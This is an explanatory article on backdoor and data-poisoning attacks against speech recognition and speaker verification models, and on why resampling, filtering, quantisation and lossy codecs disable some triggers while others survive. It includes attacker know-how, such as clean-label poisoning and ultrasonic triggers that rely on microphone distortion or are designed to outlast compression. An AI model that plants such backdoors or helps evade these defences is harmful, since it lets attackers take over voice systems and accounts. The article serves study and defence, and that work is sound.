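# Audio backdoors in speech recognition: why preprocessing disables some triggers and others survive

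## What is an audio backdoor, and what happens to a recording before the model receives it?

An audio backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a speech model during training. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary recordings, but gives an output the attacker chose when a recording contains the trigger, which is a particular sound or a particular change to the speech. Image classifiers can be backdoored in the same way. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a sticker on a stop sign, which can make a backdoored classifier report a speed limit sign. Audio triggers in published work include birdsong, ultrasonic tones, raised pitch and the echo of a particular room.

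Speech models need a lot of recorded speech and computing power, so most developers download public datasets, rent training services or start from somebody else's model, which gives attackers an opportunity to plant a backdoor. But a sound in a room passes through a microphone, filters, compression and several stages of computation before it reaches the model's first learned layer, and some triggers do not survive. Preprocessing means everything that happens to a recording before the learned layers receive it, whether as routine or as a defence.

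### A whistle that turns "stop" into "go"

A speech recognition model might sort one-second recordings into ten spoken commands, including "stop" and "go". Researchers usually train such models on a public Google dataset of 105,829 clips of 35 words, including 3,872 of "stop" and 3,880 of "go" (Warden, 2018, *Speech Commands*). An attacker who can add files to the training set takes some of the "stop" clips, adds a whistle to each, and changes their labels to "go". Planting altered examples in training data so that the model learns a backdoor is called poisoning. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, and the easiest way to match the labels of the altered clips is to give the whistle more weight than the word. The finished model classifies a plain "stop" correctly but classifies a "stop" with the whistle as "go".

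Let x be a clip, y its correct label, G(x) the same clip with the trigger, and y* the target label, here "go". The attacker wants a model f for which f(x) = y and f(G(x)) = y*. A whistle is an additive trigger because G adds a second waveform, δ, to the clip, so G(x) = x + δ. In *Going In Style*, Koffas, Pajola and colleagues (2022) applied guitar effects such as pitch shifting and distortion to the speech itself. This is a transformation trigger, where G(x) = S(x) for some transformation S, with no separate sound added.

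Three numbers describe how well an attack works. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered. Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that get the attacker's chosen output, so in the example it covers every word except "go". (Many papers shorten it to ASR, which also stands for automatic speech recognition. Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, resorted to an abbreviation of their own to get round the clash.)

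In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023) ran something close to the whistle example on ten of the Speech Commands words. Their clean convolutional network, a common type of classifier, reached 92.82% accuracy. When the same network was trained with a whistle in 5% of the examples, the attack succeeded 99.94% of the time, but accuracy on clean recordings was 93.02%, so an owner who checked only accuracy would not notice the backdoor.

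Poisoning rates are hard to compare across papers because the denominators vary. Xin and colleagues divide the poisoned examples by the whole training set. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports poisoning 10% of the source class, the class from which the attacker takes clips. This is about 5,400 of 85,511 training clips, or 6.3%. In *FlowMur*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2023) poison 70% of the target class, which is roughly 7% of the whole training set if the ten classes are equal in size.

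Papers also calculate attack success rates differently. Lan and colleagues count only triggered clips from outside the target class, Thebaud and colleagues count only clips from the source class, and Koffas and colleagues use the entire test set. With ten classes of equal size, using the entire test set gives even a clean model a success rate of about 10%, because triggered clips that already belong to the target class count as successes when the model labels them correctly.

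A higher poisoning rate usually strengthens the backdoor, but it can also reduce accuracy on clean inputs, which the model's owner would notice. In *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026), attack success rose steadily with the poisoning rate, while accuracy on clean inputs fell sharply at the highest rates.

### Changed labels and correct labels

The whistle attack leaves evidence in the dataset: a recording of the word "stop" with the label "go". Anyone who listens can spot the error. Warden had crowd workers type in the word they heard in each clip, and removed the clips where the answer did not match, so a mislabelled "stop" would probably not have survived that check. (An attacker who alters a copy of the dataset after its release escapes it, of course.)

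An attacker can avoid the mismatch by adding the whistle to recordings of the target class, "go", and leaving their correct labels unchanged. Researchers call this a clean-label attack, and they call attacks that change labels "dirty-label" or "poisoned-label". In the guitar-effects paper, Koffas and colleagues point out that volunteers who validate crowdsourced clips would find nothing wrong with the transcription of a clean-label example.

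Correct labels make the backdoor much harder to plant. A clip of "go" with a whistle still contains the word "go", and a model can get the label right from the word alone, so training does little to tie the whistle to the label. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, give essentially this explanation. Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems*, measured the gap, with a car horn as the trigger and a model that extracts the intended action from short spoken requests:

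| Share of eligible clips poisoned | Attack success rate, labels changed | Attack success rate, labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.7% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 21.0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 97.0% |

To reach even 97.0%, Li Xinyuan and colleagues had to alter the target-class clips slightly before adding the horn, so that a stand-in model confused them with the source class. This makes the spoken word a weaker clue to the label. *DRL-CLBA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose, and moves the poisoned clips close to triggered ones in a model's internal representation.

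Labels also help to explain why the whistle that worked almost perfectly for Xin and colleagues reached an attack success rate of only 36.17% when Lan and colleagues used it as a baseline with correct labels. But labels probably don't explain the whole difference. Xin and colleagues passed 90% with correct labels using the sound of rain over the full length of each clip, whereas triggers in Lan and colleagues' tests lasted half a clip by default.

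### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker that researchers commonly assume can only supply data. Cai and colleagues define this attacker as someone who can modify a training set before releasing it but knows nothing about the model's structure, loss function or training schedule. Lan and colleagues restrict the attacker further, allowing access to only one class. Li Xinyuan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows more, including the architecture and training recipe, but not the random seed.

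An attacker who controls training can do much more, such as adjusting the trigger and the model to fit each other. An attacker can gain this control when a company outsources its training or downloads a finished model. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026) assumes this kind of attacker, which is prudent for a defence. Two recent papers extend the threat to large pretrained models. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026), the attacker publishes an altered model that others then adapt to their own tasks. In Krčo and colleagues' work, the attacker controls the adaptation itself.

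Papers define "gray-box" differently. In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call an attacker who can only poison data "gray-box" and one who controls training "white-box". In *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) use "grey-box" for an attacker who sees a model's confidence scores but not its parameters.

An attacker who only supplies data does not normally choose the sampling rate, features or noise removal, and so cannot guarantee that a trigger will survive them. An attacker who uploads a file can edit the waveform directly, but a trigger sent through the air must first pass through a room and a microphone. Wang and colleagues observe that most earlier work stays in the digital domain. In those experiments, the trigger is added to a finished file, so it does not pass through the room or microphone.

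### From the microphone to the model

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage. If someone says "stop" near a phone while a whistle sounds, the recording contains the sum of the speech, the whistle and their echoes, with no direct record of which part came from which source. Microphones also respond unevenly to different frequencies, and their response fades above a limit that is often higher than people expect. Many standard microphones pick up near-ultrasound, roughly 18 to 22 kHz. In a test by Koffas and colleagues, a laptop played a 21 kHz tone that the experimenters could not hear, and a phone picked it up.

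Next the hardware measures the voltage at regular intervals. Speech systems commonly take 16,000 samples a second (16 kHz). Samples can represent only frequencies below half the sampling rate, here 8 kHz. Higher frequencies show up in the samples as lower ones, an error called aliasing. For example, a 21 kHz tone sampled at 16 kHz produces the same numbers as a 5 kHz tone, because 21 − 16 = 5. An anti-aliasing filter prevents this by removing everything above the limit before sampling, or before conversion to a lower rate.

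The filter and the sampling together keep the waveform below 8 kHz, which is enough for intelligible speech and for an ordinary whistle at a few kilohertz. They discard everything higher, and a later conversion back to a higher rate does not restore it. Rounding loses a little more: 16-bit samples allow 65,536 levels, and finer detail disappears. (Xin and colleagues once give the rate of Speech Commands as 44.1 kHz. Warden's figure of 16 kHz is the right one, and Xin and colleagues rely on it themselves when they explain why an ultrasonic trigger failed on that dataset.)

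A codec compresses the recording for storage or transmission. Lossless codecs such as FLAC keep every sample. Lossy codecs such as MP3 and Opus split the sound into frequency bands and use a model of human hearing to predict what a listener will miss, typically faint sounds close to louder ones in time and frequency. They store those sounds coarsely or drop them, which can remove detail that a classifier uses. A file in an uncompressed format may have been compressed earlier. Warden's clips, for example, came from web browsers as compressed OGG files and were later converted to uncompressed WAV.

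Level normalisation multiplies a whole clip by one factor so that its peak or average strength reaches a set value. This removes the clip's absolute loudness but keeps the ratio of speech to whistle the same, since the factor applies to both. Automatic gain control can change that ratio because its factor varies during the recording. A loud whistle just before a word, for example, can cause it to turn down the word that follows.

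Voice activity detection finds the parts of a recording that contain speech and passes only those on. It removes silence and, if it can tell speech from other sounds, isolated noises. Sounds that overlap a word remain, so a whistle during "stop" stays in the recording, while one in the pause before it may be removed. Krčo and colleagues cite work by Bartolini and colleagues in which such a detector countered triggers unrelated to speech. Simpler tools select audio by energy alone. Warden cut each 1.5-second recording down to its loudest second, and a rule like that could select a loud whistle as easily as the word.

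Many models receive a spectrogram instead of the waveform. A spectrogram is a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. To make one, software cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows, commonly 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and uses a Fourier transform to compute how strong each frequency is in each window. The spectrogram keeps the energy at each point and usually drops the phase, i.e. where each wave is in its cycle. Mel filters then pool neighbouring frequencies into bands, narrow at the low end and wide at the high end, roughly matching human hearing. This loses the detail inside each band. A logarithm then compresses the range of strengths. The transcription model Whisper works from a spectrogram of this kind.

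Most of the Speech Commands experiments above go one step further and compute mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. A cosine transform describes the shape of the band energies across frequency, and the software typically keeps only the first few coefficients. These keep the broad outline, which reflects the shape of the speaker's mouth and throat and therefore the sound spoken, but lose the finer ripples, including much of the evidence about pitch. With Lan and colleagues' settings, a one-second clip of 16,000 samples shrinks to about 32 windows of 13 coefficients, or 416 numbers. A trigger that leaves those numbers unchanged cannot affect the model.

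Real systems reorder these steps and skip some. A few models, such as HuBERT, take the waveform directly and learn features during training.

### How loud is a trigger?

A trigger's chances depend partly on its strength relative to the speech. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, with the speech as the signal and the trigger as the noise. Lan and colleagues and Xin and Lv both use this form:

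$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{\sum_t x(t)^2}{\sum_t \delta(t)^2}\ \text{decibels (dB)}$$

Here, x(t) represents the speech samples and δ(t) represents the trigger samples at the level the attacker adds them. A higher figure means a quieter trigger.

Lan and colleagues use 30 dB by default. That is a power ratio of 10³, so the trigger has a thousandth of the speech's power. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so the trigger has about 1/32 of the speech's amplitude (√1000 ≈ 31.6). Where the speech in a 16-bit file swings to around ±8,000, a trigger of similar shape swings to around ±250. The sums run over the whole clip, so a trigger that lasts half the clip has the same energy in half the time. While it sounds, it has 1/500 of the speech's average power and about 1/22 of its amplitude.

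That is faint compared with the noise in ordinary noise tests. For example, *Combination of Time-domain, Frequency-domain, and Cepstral-domain Acoustic Features for Speech Commands Classification* (2022) adds noise to the same dataset at 20, 10 and 0 dB, and at 0 dB noise and speech have equal power. But a trigger can be too faint to work. In one experiment by Li Xinyuan and colleagues, a model trained with the car horn at 20 dB had an attack success rate of 99.4% when they added the horn to test clips at 30 dB, 67.0% at 40 dB and 10.9% at 50 dB.

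Some papers give the trigger's loudness as a proportion instead. Thebaud and colleagues add a hand clap at 10% of its volume, and Xin and colleagues multiply their trigger by a "blend ratio". Both scale the trigger relative to its own original recording rather than the speech, so converting the figures to a signal-to-noise ratio requires the audio files.

### Three speech tasks

Research on audio backdoors mainly studies classification, according to Wang and colleagues, and "speech recognition" in a paper's title often means choosing among just ten words. This kind of command classification suits small models that run constantly on a phone to detect a single word. Warden notes that most of their input is silence, background noise or unrelated speech. A trigger only has to change one choice from a short list. Full transcription involves a long series of predictions that depend on one another,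 so an attack that works on ten commands may not work for full transcription.

Speaker recognition concerns who is talking, whatever the words. Kamel and colleagues distinguish verification from identification. A verification system compares a voice with the stored voiceprint of one claimed person and accepts it if the similarity passes a threshold. An identification system picks one person from a known group, with or without the option to reject strangers. In a backdoor attack on speaker recognition, the target label is a person, so a working trigger could give an attacker access to someone else's account. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025), a single poisoned model learns several triggers, each tied to its own target speaker.

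Full transcription has no list of classes, so the target label becomes a phrase or an edit to whatever the person said. Word error rate replaces benign accuracy. It is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Krčo and colleagues trained a version of Whisper to replace one person's speech with a fixed phrase, and it did so for 90.2% of that person's unseen clips. Its word error rate on ordinary speech rose from 3.46% to 4.15% on a benchmark whose material they had also used in training, and from 6.69% to 13.24% on a benchmark that was new to the model.

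## How do filtering, resampling and compression break a trigger?

A backdoored model has learned to respond to its trigger in one particular form. If preprocessing changes that form, the response can weaken or vanish. During training the model learns from x + δ, the speech plus the trigger. In use it receives h(x + δ), where h stands for the preprocessing. To see what remains of the trigger, compare the processed clip with and without it:

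$$r = h(x+\delta) - h(x)$$

If r is zero, the model receives the same input with or without the trigger, so the backdoor cannot activate. If r equals δ, the trigger is unchanged. Otherwise, r may be a fainter copy of δ, or just as strong but with a different pitch or shape.

For a linear operation, such as a filter or a fixed change of volume, h(x + δ) = h(x) + h(δ). What remains of the trigger is then r = h(δ), which does not depend on the speech it is added to. Rounding and lossy compression are not linear, so the same trigger can survive in one clip and disappear from another.

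The effect of preprocessing also depends on whether it happens during training. Many operations are part of the model's standard input processing, so they apply to the training data too. The model then receives h(x + δ) in both training and use, and the operation stops the trigger only if it removes nearly all of it. An operation that happens only in use, such as the compression in a phone call, can also stop a trigger by changing it. But it changes the speech as well, so accuracy on ordinary recordings may fall if the model wasn't trained on speech in that form.

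### A small change to a trigger

In *GDBACK*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a trigger has to match the one used in training. Their trigger is an all-pass filter, which leaves the strength of every frequency unchanged but delays some frequencies more than others. They trained a speaker identification model with the delay centred on 4,000 Hz, and the attack succeeded on 98.7% of test clips. When they moved the centre to 3,500 Hz without retraining, the success rate fell to 0.9%. At 4,500 Hz it was 1.5%, and at centres further from 4,000 Hz it was zero.

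When Xiong and colleagues trained a new model for each centre frequency and tested it at that same frequency, the attack worked over a broad range. The failures at 3,500 and 4,500 Hz therefore came from testing at a different frequency from the one used in training, not from anything special about 4,000 Hz.

The model was more tolerant of changes in strength. The trigger normally applies the same filter ten times in a row. With six passes the attack still succeeded 67.9% of the time, and with four it succeeded 16.6% of the time. Fourteen passes, a stronger trigger than the model had learned, gave 99.9%. The car horn that Li Xinyuan and colleagues tested faded in a similar way as they made it quieter. A weakened trigger seems to fail gradually, then, whereas a modest shift in frequency made this one fail at once. (A sound that covers many frequencies, such as a car horn, might tolerate a shift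 better.)

### Low-pass filtering

A low-pass filter lets through frequencies below a cutoff and weakens those above it, usually by a lot but not completely. A filter that reduces a frequency by 60 dB divides its amplitude by 1,000, so a trigger at that frequency with an amplitude of 250 in a 16-bit file shrinks to 0.25. Since the file stores samples as whole numbers, that is too small to change most of them.

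The filter removes sounds based only on their frequency. A 3 kHz whistle passes through a filter with an 8 kHz cutoff almost unchanged (h(δ) ≈ δ), so the trigger survives. A cutoff low enough to remove the whistle would also remove much of what distinguishes one consonant from another. To remove the whistle and keep the speech, a defender needs a method that can separate the two, such as noise removal or a network trained to clean recordings.

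Many recordings pass through a traditional telephone channel, which keeps only roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz. When Krčo and colleagues applied this limit to their backdoored Whisper model, in which one person's voice is the trigger, the attack success rate fell from 90.2% to 53.2%. Added noise at 10 dB lowered it only to 81.4%, and moderate room echo to 83.5%. They suggest that some of the cues to the speaker's identity lie outside the telephone band. That is plausible, though the attack may also have weakened because the filtered voice sounded different from the training clips. The telephone result varied a lot between training runs, so the exact figure is not very reliable. The phase trigger of Xiong and colleagues survived a 3.4 kHz low-pass filter that ruined ordinary speaker recognition in two of their three models.

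The "filter" that Lan and colleagues tested as a defence deletes randomly chosen samples from the waveform instead of removing a range of frequencies. Deleting 10% of a one-second clip sampled at 16 kHz leaves 14,400 samples, which last 0.9 seconds at the original rate. This raises every frequency by about 11% and adds irregular jumps. As they deleted more samples, the attack success rate fell for both their own optimised trigger and the baseline whistle, but accuracy on clean clips fell too. The experiment supports the idea that distortion can break a trigger, but it doesn't show how well a low-pass filter works.

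### Why 16 kHz audio cannot hold a 21 kHz tone

Resampling a recording to a lower rate filters it again and lowers the highest frequency it can contain. That limit is half the sampling rate, so a 21 kHz tone needs a rate above 42 kHz.

At 16 kHz, aliasing turns the tone into one at 5 kHz because the wave completes 21,000 / 16,000 = 1.3125 cycles between one sample and the next. The whole cycle leaves no mark, and the remaining 0.3125 of a cycle gives 0.3125 × 16,000 = 5,000 cycles a second. The same calculation for other common rates gives:

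| Sampling rate | Highest frequency it can hold | 21 kHz tone with an ideal anti-aliasing filter | 21 kHz tone without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kHz | 4 kHz | absent | appears at 3 kHz |
| 16 kHz | 8 kHz | absent | appears at 5 kHz |
| 24 kHz | 12 kHz | absent | appears at 3 kHz |
| 32 kHz | 16 kHz | absent | appears at 11 kHz |
| 44.1 kHz | 22.05 kHz | present | present at 21 kHz |
| 48 kHz | 24 kHz | present | present at 21 kHz |

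A good anti-aliasing filter makes r zero at any of the first four rates. Without the filter, r is a tone at the wrong frequency. A model that learned to respond to 21 kHz would probably not respond to this tone, and a person could hear it on playback.

Audio sampled at 16 kHz cannot contain an ultrasonic tone, so the label "ultrasonic" can mislead in papers that use such data. *Modulation-Based Backdoors* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its attacks with a baseline labelled "Ultrasonic", which reaches attack success rates between 93.21% and 97.70% on two speaker datasets, LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb1. Researchers normally use both datasets at 16 kHz, as Xiong and colleagues do. To get such high rates, the experimenters may have converted the recordings to a higher sampling rate before adding the tone, or they may have generated the tone directly at 16 kHz. Software that computes samples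 from a formula has no anti-aliasing filter unless somebody adds one, so a request for a 21 kHz tone would produce a 5 kHz tone. The model could learn that tone easily, but it would be audible. The ultrasonic trigger that Xin and colleagues tried on 16 kHz data failed, as it should if a filter had removed it.

### The ultrasonic trigger of Koffas and colleagues

Koffas and colleagues, who introduced the ultrasonic trigger, avoided this problem by converting the Speech Commands recordings from 16 kHz to 44.1 kHz before adding a 21 kHz tone. They used two versions of the dataset, one with ten words and 21,312 clips and the other with 30 words and 58,252 clips. The tone lasted between 20 milliseconds and one second. The attacker changed the labels of the poisoned clips and knew nothing about the model.

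They attacked three networks: a small convolutional network with about 285,000 parameters, a large one with about 6 million, and a recurrent network with an attention layer, which gives some moments in the clip more weight than others. They ran each experiment 15 times. For the convolutional networks, most experiments poisoned at most 80 training clips, which is 0.59% of the ten-word training set and 0.21% of the 30-word set. Some triggers worked more than 99% of the time with less than 0.5% of the data poisoned. Longer tones and more poisoned clips raised the success rate. The recurrent network was harder to attack. Even with a 20-millisecond tone in 200 training clips, its attention layer gave the trigger no particular weight.

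Accuracy on clean clips barely changed in most cases. The largest drop in average accuracy was from 95.1% to 93.5%, for the large network with 30 words, where results varied widely between runs.

These figures probably overstate how well the trigger works. The conversion to 44.1 kHz added no high frequencies, so the clean clips had almost nothing between 8 and 22 kHz. The networks received mel-frequency cepstral coefficients computed from 40 frequency bands. If those bands covered the full range, the top one ran from roughly 18 to 22 kHz and was practically empty except when the trigger was present. Genuine 44.1 kHz recordings contain hiss, background noise and the upper part of sounds like "s", so the same tone would stand out less.

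Koffas and colleagues also tested the trigger over the air. They put a poisoned version of the small network into an Android app that recognises ten words, and played the tone from a laptop and from inexpensive home cinema speakers. The phone lay next to the source or up to 1.5 metres away. The attack success rate with the laptop was high only when the phone was right beside it, but with the speakers it stayed above 80% up to a metre away.

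But the backdoor activated reliably only in silence. When somebody spoke one of the other command words at a normal level, the tone was too weak to change the result, although it worked better when the person spoke quietly or held the phone further from their mouth. The attack is therefore less useful than it appeared in the digital tests, since it could make the app report a word that nobody had said but usually could not replace one spoken word with another. Koffas and colleagues attribute the failures during speech to the tone's low volume. The empty upper band in the training clips may also have contributed, because real speech recorded at a high rate differs in that band from anything the model had learned.

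The study's attack depends on a high sampling rate in both training and use. Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that 16 kHz is the preferred rate for speech recognition, but reply that popular speech-to-text services accept higher rates. However, a service can accept a 44.1 kHz file and still convert it to 16 kHz before the model receives it, as Whisper's standard software does. They also concede that a low-pass filter could defeat the attack, but worry that it would slow down a small device or interfere with uses such as music classification. An ordinary speech model needs no additional filter, because conversion to 16 kHz already includes one.

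### How ultrasound can get past the filter

The sampling limit applies to the electrical signal that the hardware measures, which can differ from the sound in the room. A perfect microphone would produce a voltage exactly proportional to the air pressure. Real ones add a small distortion that depends partly on the square of the input. If two tones arrive together, and A and B stand for their phases at a given moment, the squared part is:

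$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2A + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2B + \cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B)$$

The last term is a new tone at the difference between the two frequencies. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) gives an example with tones of 25 and 30 kHz, neither of which a person can hear. The paper is about spoken commands hidden in ultrasound, not backdoors. The squared term produces tones at 5, 50, 55 and 60 kHz, and the low-pass filter removes all but the 5 kHz tone. *SUAD* (2025) describes how the same effect can recover a whole voice signal from ultrasound.

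The 5 kHz tone arises inside the microphone, before the filter and the sampling, so it is already in the recording that software receives. Because it lies among ordinary speech frequencies, neither conversion to 16 kHz nor a further low-pass filter at 8 kHz will remove it.

The Silent Manipulator, a backdoor attack described in *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024), exploits the way microphones distort ultrasound. The triggers in its poisoned training clips imitate what a microphone records when it picks up the attacker's ultrasound. The model therefore learns the trigger in the form it will later receive, and the attack does not need a high sampling rate. Koffas and colleagues deliberately left microphone distortion out of their study.

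The Silent Manipulator still has three limits. Its trigger is inaudible in the room, but the poisoned training files contain it at audible frequencies, where someone who inspects them might notice it. The attack also needs a microphone to mix the ultrasonic tones down to those frequencies. If an attacker uploads a file containing the tones instead, conversion to 16 kHz removes them. Finally, distortion differs between microphones, so a trigger that imitates one device may match another less well.

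### Rounding the samples

Amplitude quantisation rounds each sample to a coarser set of levels. For a 16-bit sample s and a step size q, the result is:

$$\hat{s} = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(s/q)$$

If speech peaks at ±8,000, a trigger peaks at ±250, and quantization rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of 1,024, the trigger disappears during pauses in the speech. Its samples are all less than 512 from zero, so they round to zero.

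During speech, rounding can either erase the trigger or enlarge it. If the speech sample is 300 and the trigger adds 20, both 300 and 320 round to 0, and the trigger is lost. But if the speech sample is 500, then 500 rounds to 0 and 520 rounds to 1,024, a change about 50 times the size of the trigger. Over many samples, these occasional jumps preserve some of the trigger's pattern, mixed with a lot of rounding noise. The noise has a root-mean-square strength of about 296, compared with 177 for a steady tone that swings to ±250. The tone may still show up in a spectrogram, though, because it stays at one frequency while the noise spreads over all of them. The rounding also badly degrades the speech, which is left with only about 17 levels.

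The case for quantisation as a defence comes mainly from work on adversarial inputs, which are recordings altered to fool an already trained model without poisoning its training data. *WaveGuard* (2021) uses quantisation because these alterations tend to have small amplitudes. It also tests converting audio to a lower sampling rate and back, because discarding samples could remove much of the alteration. Both arguments apply to a faint backdoor trigger, but much less to a loud one or to a change that runs through the whole voice.

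*EmoBack* (2024) tested coarser rounding as a defence against backdoors in speaker identification, where the trigger was the emotional tone of a speaker's voice. Rounding generally reduced both the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean speech. When the trigger was sadness, however, accuracy fell while the attack success rate stayed high. A median filter, which replaces each sample with the middle value among its neighbours, had a similar but milder effect.

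The third defence in *EmoBack* reduces the sampling rate and then restores it. Accuracy mostly fell, and with some sad triggers the attack success rate rose at the lowest rates. As the paper defines it, halving the rate means keeping every second sample, and restoring it means filling the gaps with zeros, with no anti-aliasing filter at either stage. In 16 kHz audio, this leaves a 6 kHz sound at 6 kHz with half its amplitude and adds a copy at 2 kHz. Proper resampling to 8 kHz would have removed that sound. The result is therefore some evidence about the effect of distortion, but little evidence about what happens when a system discards the upper frequencies. None of the three defences lowered the attack success rate much without a serious loss of accuracy.

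### What lossy compression discards

Uncompressed 16-bit audio at 16 kHz takes 256,000 bits per second. Opus, the codec used in many internet calls and voice messages, can run at 16,000 bits per second, one sixteenth as much. Most of the reduction again comes from rounding. The codec rounds each frequency component with its own step size, using larger steps where a listener would not notice the error. At low bitrates the steps grow, and many of the highest frequencies disappear.

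A trigger's survival depends on its frequency and the sounds around it. The codec may round a faint component to zero when it is close in frequency to a loud vowel, but preserve the same component in a quiet passage. A clearly audible whistle in the middle of the speech range should mostly survive, because the codec encodes it like any other audible sound.

Early tests on adversarial inputs raised hopes that compression would be a general defence. *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) passed altered recordings through MP3 because the format drops sound below the threshold of hearing and might drop the adversarial noise too. The study also trained separate recognisers on uncompressed speech and on speech at three levels of compression. This helps separate the codec's effect on the attack from its effect on ordinary recognition, since a recogniser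 trained only on uncompressed speech may do badly on MP3 files even without an attack. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the MP3 study found that compression removes alterations of this kind.

Few studies have directly tested how MP3, AAC or Opus affects backdoor triggers. Xiong and colleagues tested four preprocessing operations and *EmoBack* tested three, but none was a codec. In *CBA*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed a backdoor for settings that involve audio compression, with a different trigger for each clip, and report that it is effective and robust. This is evidence that an attacker who plans for compression can build a backdoor that works in those settings, but it doesn't show whether compression would remove a trigger designed without compression in mind.

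*MASTERKEY* (2023) comes closest to a realistic test, attacking speaker verification over a real telephone network. The attacker called a phone and played the trigger into the call, and the verification model processed the audio that arrived. The attack was much weaker unless the attacker had prepared the trigger using a simulation of the channel. With that preparation, the average attack success rate across six poisoned models was above 60%. This result fits the mismatch explanation well. But a phone call involves a loudspeaker, a microphone, a narrow frequency band and a codec, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the weakening the codec caused.

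### Can an alteration outlast compression?

Roh and colleagues studied the codec on its own, though with adversarial inputs rather than backdoors. They attacked audio language models, which take sound as input and reply in text, and counted a success when the reply contained the attacker's chosen words. They compared two ways of altering a recording. One changed the waveform directly. The other changed the internal representation of a neural codec, a neural network that compresses audio, and then converted the result back into sound. They optimised both to withstand Opus, at the same overall loudness.

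In a banking scenario with 50 recordings, the alteration made through the neural codec succeeded 88% of the time after Opus compression at 128 kilobits a second, compared with 26% for the waveform alteration. After MP3 compression at the same bitrate, which neither method was designed for, the rates were 88% and 24%. After AAC compression, they fell to 2% and 0%. Against a different model in the same scenario, the neural-codec method succeeded 66% of the time after AAC, so the effect of a codec can depend on the model being attacked.

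Roh and colleagues offer an explanation based on frequency. The alteration made through the neural codec had 88.4% of its energy below 4 kHz, where codecs use most of their bits, compared with 70.1% for the waveform alteration. Within any one frequency range, Opus preserved the two alterations about equally well. At 16 kilobits a second, the similarity of either alteration to its original form was about 0.76 below 400 Hz and about 0.3 above 4 kHz, on a scale where 1 means the same shape.

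The gap between the methods may overstate what compression removed. The waveform attack did about equally badly at every Opus bitrate from 64 to 192 kilobits a second, although compression is much gentler at the top of that range. If the codec were the main obstacle, success should have risen with the bitrate, so the attack may simply have been weak from the start. Compression also weakened the stronger method. Against the second model, its success in the banking scenario fell from 82% without compression to 36% with Opus at 16 kilobits a second. In a separate test on music, a version that Roh and colleagues had not optimised against compression failed every time at 32 kilobits a second or below.

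It is uncertain how much of this applies to backdoors. The finding about frequency should apply, because it describes the codec, not the model. An additive trigger with most of its energy in the lower speech range should lose less than one that depends on high frequencies. Loudness is a bigger problem for the comparison. The alterations in the main comparison had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5.8 dB, or roughly a quarter of the power of the original sound. That is about 260 times the power, relative to the speech, of the 30 dB trigger that Lan and colleagues use by default, and a codec could easily round away a sound that faint. On the other hand, a poisoned model has learned its trigger from many different clips, so it may respond to a damaged copy where an adversarial input would fail. Only tests of the same backdoor with several codecs and bitrates would show which effect matters more.

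## Do audible triggers fail as well?

Papers on audio backdoors often say in passing that preprocessing disables triggers. Xiong and colleagues, for example, write in their review of earlier work that filtering, resampling, quantisation and compression can disrupt a trigger, and they make no exception for audible sounds. Other papers imply that audible sounds are safer for the attacker. Lan and colleagues describe natural sounds as a way to avoid the low-pass filter that defeats ultrasound. *Hidden in Plain Sound*, by Bartolini and colleagues, mentions the same weakness of ultrasound before settling on everyday sounds.

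Whether people can hear a sound has little to do with whether processing can remove it. Most people can hear a 12 kHz beep, but resampling the audio to 16 kHz removes it because that rate only keeps frequencies below 8 kHz. People in the room can't hear ultrasound, but if the microphone shifts it down to 5 kHz, it stays in the recording.

Xin and Lv describe one of their triggers as an ultrasonic pulse that people cannot hear, but they give its frequency as 6 kHz, which almost anyone can hear. Audio sampled at 16 kHz can represent a 6 kHz tone, and this trigger activated the backdoor in a small convolutional network 99.65% of the time on Speech Commands.

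### Rain, whistles and birdsong

The whistle attack described earlier was part of a larger comparison. Xin and colleagues tested rain, a whistle and a bird call, with random noise and a 21 kHz tone as reference points. (The work dates from 2023, although a copy that went online in July 2026 can make it look newer.) They used 22,384 one-second clips of ten words from Speech Commands, and a second dataset of people eating 20 different foods, which contains no commands at all. In the main experiment they poisoned 5% of the training clips, changed the labels, and made the trigger as long as the clip. The attack success rates were:

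| Trigger | Spoken words, convolutional network | Spoken words, recurrent network | Eating sounds, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 99.22% | 97.74% | 99.79% |
| Whistle | 99.94% | 99.97% | 99.19% |
| Bird call | 99.38% | 96.13% | 96.78% |
| Random noise | 100% | 99.98% | 100% |
| 21 kHz tone | 14.58% | 2.45% | 99.79% |

With the three natural sounds, accuracy on clean clips fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. The 21 kHz tone worked on the eating sounds, presumably because those recordings are sampled at 44.1 kHz, the rate the paper wrongly gives for the spoken words.

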